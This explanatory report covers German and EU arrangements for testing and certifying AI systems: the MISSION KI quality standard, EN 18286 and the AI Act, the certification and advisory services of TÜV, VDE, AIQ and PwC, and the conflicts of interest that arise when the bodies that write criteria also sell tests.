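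In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission tied this presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the requirements for the high-risk system itself, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is a separate duty of the provider under Article 17. When the draft went out for comment, the standards blogger adamleonsmith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that JTC 21 intended it to provide a presumption for Article 17. Annex ZA of the German draft covers how its clauses relate to the Act. Before relying on the standard, a provider should compare the final version of that annex with the Commission's decision and with the Act as amended.

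EN 18286 is also not sufficient on its own. CEN and CENELEC describe it as one part of a larger set of standards for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the amended Act takes full effect only in 2028, so providers have some time to prepare.

Passing the MISSION KI quality standard does not create a presumption of conformity. An authority or a court may treat the report as evidence, but it does not have to assume that the result is correct. Adoption by CEN would not change this, because the presumption for AI systems concerns the high-risk requirements, which do not apply to the systems the quality standard covers.

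Formal adoption would also give the standard a permanent owner and a regular revision procedure. People outside the consortium could comment on it, and buyers could cite a stable text in their contracts. However, formal standardisation also has limits on openness. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

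### Where the path ended for MISSION KI

The VCIO method shows how research can move towards a formal standard. It began in a research report and became a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which needed the agreement of only a small project group. The next step would be a proposal to a DIN or DKE committee, or through one of them to JTC 21. If the committee accepts it, the committee drafts a text, collects public comments and puts the result to a vote. Much of the method may change, because people who did not help develop it can now influence the text.

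The quality standard builds on the VCIO method and is no closer to being a formal standard than VDE SPEC 90012 was. A DIN SPEC would have been the easiest next step.

It is not known whether the partners submitted any of their results to DIN, DKE or CEN-CENELEC. Fraunhofer IAIS and DFKI mention no submission in their project descriptions, but both descriptions predate the completion of the work. Ideas can also reach a committee without a submission, through the people who take part in it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the work on VDE SPEC 90012, has chaired JTC 21, and any expert on a mirror committee can propose wording that draws on MISSION KI.

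The IAIS catalogue is more directly connected to formal standardisation than the quality standard is. DIN was a full partner in ZERTIFIZIERTE KI, and one of the project's aims from the outset was to standardise test criteria, methods and tools.

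## Who tests, certifies and advises

Companies that want help with the quality standard, or a certificate in addition to it, can now turn to several of the organisations that wrote the standard. VDE guides companies through the assessment, AIQ has a testing framework, and PwC Germany advises on managing AI. TÜV AI.Lab has developed a joint certification programme for the TÜV companies. Much less information is public about what each organisation did within MISSION KI.

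### TÜV AI.Lab and the joint certificate

TÜV AI.Lab appears on both the 2023 and 2025 lists of MISSION KI partners, but neither describes a task specific to it. Outside the project, at an event for small and medium-sized firms in September 2024, the lab's *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024) combined an introduction to the AI Act with an exercise in classifying AI systems and a session on testing for fairness. The lab and TÜV SÜD also offer a free online tool, the AI Act Risk Navigator, which gives providers a first idea of their system's risk class.

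The lab's biggest product is the certification programme, which enters regular operation in 2027. The heads of the TÜV companies launched it in Berlin on 26 November 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV-Verband is their trade association. The programme has three options, which a company can choose separately. The journalist Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes them as follows:

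- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage deals with the risks of a particular use. Auditors study documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected input.

Suppose a firm sells software that answers families' questions about care for an elderly parent. Under Risk Coverage, auditors might ask what happens if the software gives the wrong deadline for a benefit claim. They could read the firm's rules for passing difficult cases to a human adviser, then visit the office to see whether staff follow them. Under Assurance, testers might also type in misspelt or contradictory questions and count the confident wrong answers.

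How much evidence a client must submit depends on the use and its risks. A successful client receives a certificate. Hesse points out that the certificate must make clear what the testers checked and cannot guarantee error-free AI. Hesse's overview gives no prices or detailed criteria, so a small firm cannot yet tell whether it can afford the Core Check.

Three partners took part in the pilot phase: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means care). On 7 September, TÜV-Verband wrote in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* that the pilots were still under way and that certificates would be available from the end of 2026. By late November, the association had declared the pilots a success and moved regular operation to 2027.

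It is hard to know what "success" means here. According to Hesse, the lessons from the pilots have yet to go into the final criteria, so the partners cannot have passed exactly the test that customers will take. No results seem to be public, not even basic facts such as which systems the partners submitted, what faults the testers found or whether anyone earned a certificate. Results from the police pilot would be especially interesting, because the AI Act treats some police uses of AI as high-risk but not others.

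TÜV-Verband supports its case for the programme with a forsa survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. In the survey, 73% considered voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trusted to check AI reliably, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

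The association represents the companies that will sell these certificates, and it published the figures to promote the certificates. The sample is large enough to show roughly what the public thinks, but respondents could agree that a seal is important without committing to anything. The customers for these certificates are companies, so a survey of the general public cannot show how many customers would pay.

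The survey also found that 90% saw risks in AI that nobody can currently estimate. In September the association had reported that 79% feared incalculable risks. A real rise of eleven points in so short a time seems unlikely, and a different survey or a differently worded question is a likelier explanation.

### AI Core Check and the quality standard

TÜV AI.Lab worked on both AI Core Check and the quality standard, which cover AI below the high-risk threshold. The lab probably reused something from its two years in the consortium.

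However, there is no documented link between the two, so it remains open whether the Core Check builds on the quality standard. Hesse's article does not mention MISSION KI, and Joachim Bühler, managing director of TÜV-Verband, credited the TÜV organisations with developing the Core Check's criteria together. Even a close resemblance between the two sets of criteria would prove little. According to its entry in the OECD catalogue, the quality standard is based on the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which also influenced the AI Act. A tester who started from the Act would therefore arrive at many of the same topics.

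In practice, the quality standard and the Core Check differ mainly in who makes the judgement. A provider can complete the quality standard alone and produce a report, while the Core Check requires an outside tester and leads to a certificate. A firm with a MISSION KI report should already have much of what a tester would ask for, including a description of the use case and records of its own tests. But no TÜV company appears to have promised to accept the report, so the firm should ask before assuming it will save work.

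If the two sets of criteria are compatible, the Core Check could provide the outside validation that the quality standard leaves optional. TÜV AI.Lab is well placed to publish a comparison of the two, which would be useful to providers even if it showed large gaps.

### Competing marks

The consortium set out in 2023 to create one shared seal, but three years later the TÜV name alone appears on several AI marks. TÜV SÜD, a founder of TÜV AI.Lab, has its own test mark for low-risk systems. Its first applications include factory robots and software that reduces the energy buildings waste through automatic sliding doors. The mark is available in German and English, with extra information for consumers on request.

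TÜV Saarland, which is not among the lab's founders, offers a seal called "Geprüfte KI-Anwendung" (tested AI application). Its public test requirements, *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Among other things, a company must assess the likely risks to the people affected before it uses the system, document where its data came from, keep logs during operation and show that it handles personal data lawfully. It must also define procedures for testing the system, but the requirements set no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate.

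In Austria, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre and the University of Linz also certifies AI systems, under the TRUSTED AI scheme. In September 2026 the venture was telling companies they could already get an independent certificate.

Certificates are useful because buyers cannot check everything themselves. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (Heß, Kellmeyer et al., 2023) gives the examples of baby food and lifts, whose safety hardly any consumer could judge. A certificate can show that a product meets testable requirements or that its maker followed a sound development process. TÜV Saarland's requirements mostly cover the process, while TÜV SÜD's test programmes concentrate on the product. A customer who sees "TÜV" on two chatbots may not realise that the certificates cover different things.

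Some variety in testing schemes makes sense, since a sliding door and a chatbot need different tests, and competition may keep prices down. But providers choose and pay for the mark, so a lenient scheme can draw customers away from a strict one, a risk that a shared seal would have reduced.

### VDE's guided assessments

VDE's part in MISSION KI is better documented than TÜV AI.Lab's, mainly because the quality standard takes its structure from VDE SPEC 90012. VDE wrote in its November 2025 announcement that its experience in product testing and standardisation had made a "significant contribution" to turning abstract requirements into practice. This is VDE's own assessment, but the standard's visible use of the specification makes it believable.

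VDE now offers guided assessments against the quality standard. The service starts with a workshop in which VDE's consultants explain the standard, analyse the client's use case and prepare the protection needs analysis and the grading. VDE and the client then pass the work back and forth and document the results together at the end. VDE gives no list of documents to submit, but the client needs at least the use case description and the evidence that the standard requires.

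The client receives an assessment report that shows how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve. VDE sells the service as consulting and offers a free 30-minute first conversation. A report written with a consultant's help is still a self-assessment, so the client should not present it as outside validation. Outside validation would require someone who had no part in preparing the file.

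For a start-up, the help may be worth paying for, because an experienced consultant should notice a missing test or an implausibly low protection need that the founders might overlook. But the consultant's fee, which VDE does not publish, reduces the savings that made self-assessment attractive to small firms.

### AIQ's testing framework

AIQ is on both lists of partners without a separate task, so its contribution to the quality standard is as hard to identify as TÜV AI.Lab's.

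Its main offer today is the AI Quality Testing Framework. According to VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026), companies in any industry can use it to test all kinds of AI models for trustworthiness and security, at every level of testing. The aim is to find problems before they appear in production, with customers or during an audit. The announcement does not specify which tests the framework contains, what a client has to provide or what the final report looks like, and it does not link the framework to the quality standard. The two may examine different things, because the quality standard assesses a whole system in one use, while VDE describes the framework as a test for models.

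On 1 July 2026, Joachim Bürkle took over as managing director from Cord Schlötelburg, who moved to a new role at VDE. Bürkle had worked since 2014 at DB Systel, the IT subsidiary of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, most recently as a product owner in a unit for innovation and new ventures. Beate Mand, who chairs AIQ's supervisory board, called him the right person to establish the framework on the market. This suggests a move from developing methods to selling them. Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, said the company's strategy would continue.

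Little is known about AIQ's work outside Germany. Mand mentioned projects with "various partners" since the company's founding but did not name them.

VDE also describes AIQ as an organisation that independently evaluates and audits AI and gives companies a seal of quality. Yet according to the July announcement, it helps companies evaluate and improve their AI. AIQ can do both jobs, but its verdict on a system is less independent if its staff have just helped to improve it. A client who wants the seal therefore has reason to ask whether the same people do both.

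### PwC Germany's two roles

*Responsible AI*, PwC Germany's undated description of the project, gives the firm's task as developing and testing standards for AI quality and testing, and establishing a voluntary quality label. PwC shared this task with the rest of the consortium. acatech gave Hendrik Reese the title "Project Lead at PwC Germany", which means that Reese led PwC's part of the work. Overall responsibility lay with acatech, and there is no public evidence that PwC coordinated the other five members under acatech.

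PwC's advisory business is separate from the project. PwC Germany's *AI Governance* offers clients a framework for governing AI, methods for assessing risks and largely automated controls. A client would presumably have to give the advisers an overview of its AI systems and existing rules. In return it gets a way of managing AI across the company, including who may approve a new system and who must monitor it afterwards. The advice covers the organisation, and the client does not receive a certificate for any particular system.

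According to a speaker biography, PwC partner Reese developed an official AI audit catalogue for a government agency and designed governance frameworks for large corporations. The catalogue might be the BSI's AIC4 criteria, which are among the sources of the quality standard. This is uncertain because the biography describes the catalogue as aligned with the AI Act, and AIC4 is older than the Act. If the catalogue is AIC4, PwC's influence on the standard began before MISSION KI.

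PwC's description of the project appears next to an advertisement that calls CertifAI "an independent certification body". That label was already debatable when PwC was one of CertifAI's three owners. After PwC became the sole owner, a client could have bought advice from PwC and a certificate from CertifAI, if CertifAI was still issuing certificates.

### Tasks reserved by law

The services above are voluntary and give the seller no official powers. EU law reserves some other tasks for public authorities and state-approved bodies. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. They can demand documents, order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and take action against providers that break the rules. Only DAkkS may accredit testing and certification bodies in Germany, and only notified bodies may carry out the compulsory outside assessments. A notifying authority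 designates and supervises the notified bodies.

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but Germany's digital ministry did not publish a draft of the necessary law until that September. Under the draft, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy, would be both the main market surveillance authority and the notifying authority. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in regulated financial services. Authorities that already monitored products such as medical devices would remain responsible for AI in those products, and DAkkS would handle accreditation. These responsibilities may have changed since the draft, so it is worth checking the current text of the law.

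None of the four partners calls itself a notified body under the AI Act when describing its AI services. TÜV SÜD writes in an undated text that the designation procedures are still under way. The TÜV companies are more likely candidates for designation than TÜV AI.Lab, because they already test and certify products while the lab develops methods for them.

TÜV SÜD also states that AI in higher risk classes must go through a notified body, but the law requires this in fewer cases. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need a notified body, for example if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, existing product rules determine whether a notified body is needed.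 The market for compulsory assessments is therefore smaller than TÜV SÜD's wording suggests, which may help to explain the testing companies' interest in voluntary certificates.

### Writing the criteria and selling the tests

One objection to this arrangement is that organisations that helped write the criteria now earn money from applying similar ones. They could favour requirements that suit their own tools, or make the criteria so complicated that a small firm has to hire an expert. An adviser who also judges the result has a reason to be lenient, because a poor grade reflects badly on the advice.

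The research partners also have commercial ties. Fraunhofer IAIS publishes an assessment catalogue, assesses systems for clients and is building a tool to detect bias in training data for an international technology corporation. DFKI runs a joint lab with PwC Germany, and PwC can use the expertise it gains there in client projects.

The testing industry also lobbies for more testing. In TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the association and TÜV AI.Lab call for independent tests of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband demanded that independent bodies check powerful models before they reach the market. The proposals may well be good, but the association's members could gain work from them.

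The best defence of the choice of partners is that people who have tested real systems know which requirements a tester can check. A committee without them might demand "full transparency" without defining it. This is a good reason to include testers, but it does not explain why the consortium had no consumer organisation or small AI provider to balance them. A formal standards committee would at least have been open to such groups.

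Another defence is to have different staff or different companies give advice and carry out assessments. VDE and AIQ are separate organisations, as are PwC and CertifAI. But Mand is also deputy chair of the VDE Group's executive board, and a parent company profits from its subsidiary's work. Separation is more convincing if the two companies do not share clients.

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, bars them from consulting for the clients they certify. The AI Act also forbids notified bodies from doing consulting work that could compromise their independence. Neither rule stops a certification body from writing its own criteria. These rules apply in full only to bodies that seek accreditation or designation, and a company can launch a voluntary mark without either.

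Publishing test criteria openly is the most direct way to address the concern that they serve the partners' own interests. The testing portal for the quality standard is open source, so a provider can use it without hiring any of the partners, and a rival consultancy can build a service on it. If a requirement served only to create work for consultants, outsiders could spot it and object. TÜV Saarland also publishes its test requirements, though in much less detail. AIQ and the TÜV companies could publish the criteria for the AI Quality Testing Framework and AI Core Check before asking customers to trust them.

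The quality standard is evidence against the harshest form of the objection. A compulsory outside test would have brought the testing companies steady work, yet the consortium produced a procedure that a firm can complete alone. The TÜV companies now sell an independent check for the same class of systems, but nothing suggests that they kept the standard weak so that they could sell it.

The conflict of interest is mild in VDE's guided assessments, as long as clients describe the report honestly. It is more serious when the same group of companies gives the advice and issues the certificate. A buyer who receives a report or certificate should ask who prepared the evidence, who graded it and whether the same group was paid for both.
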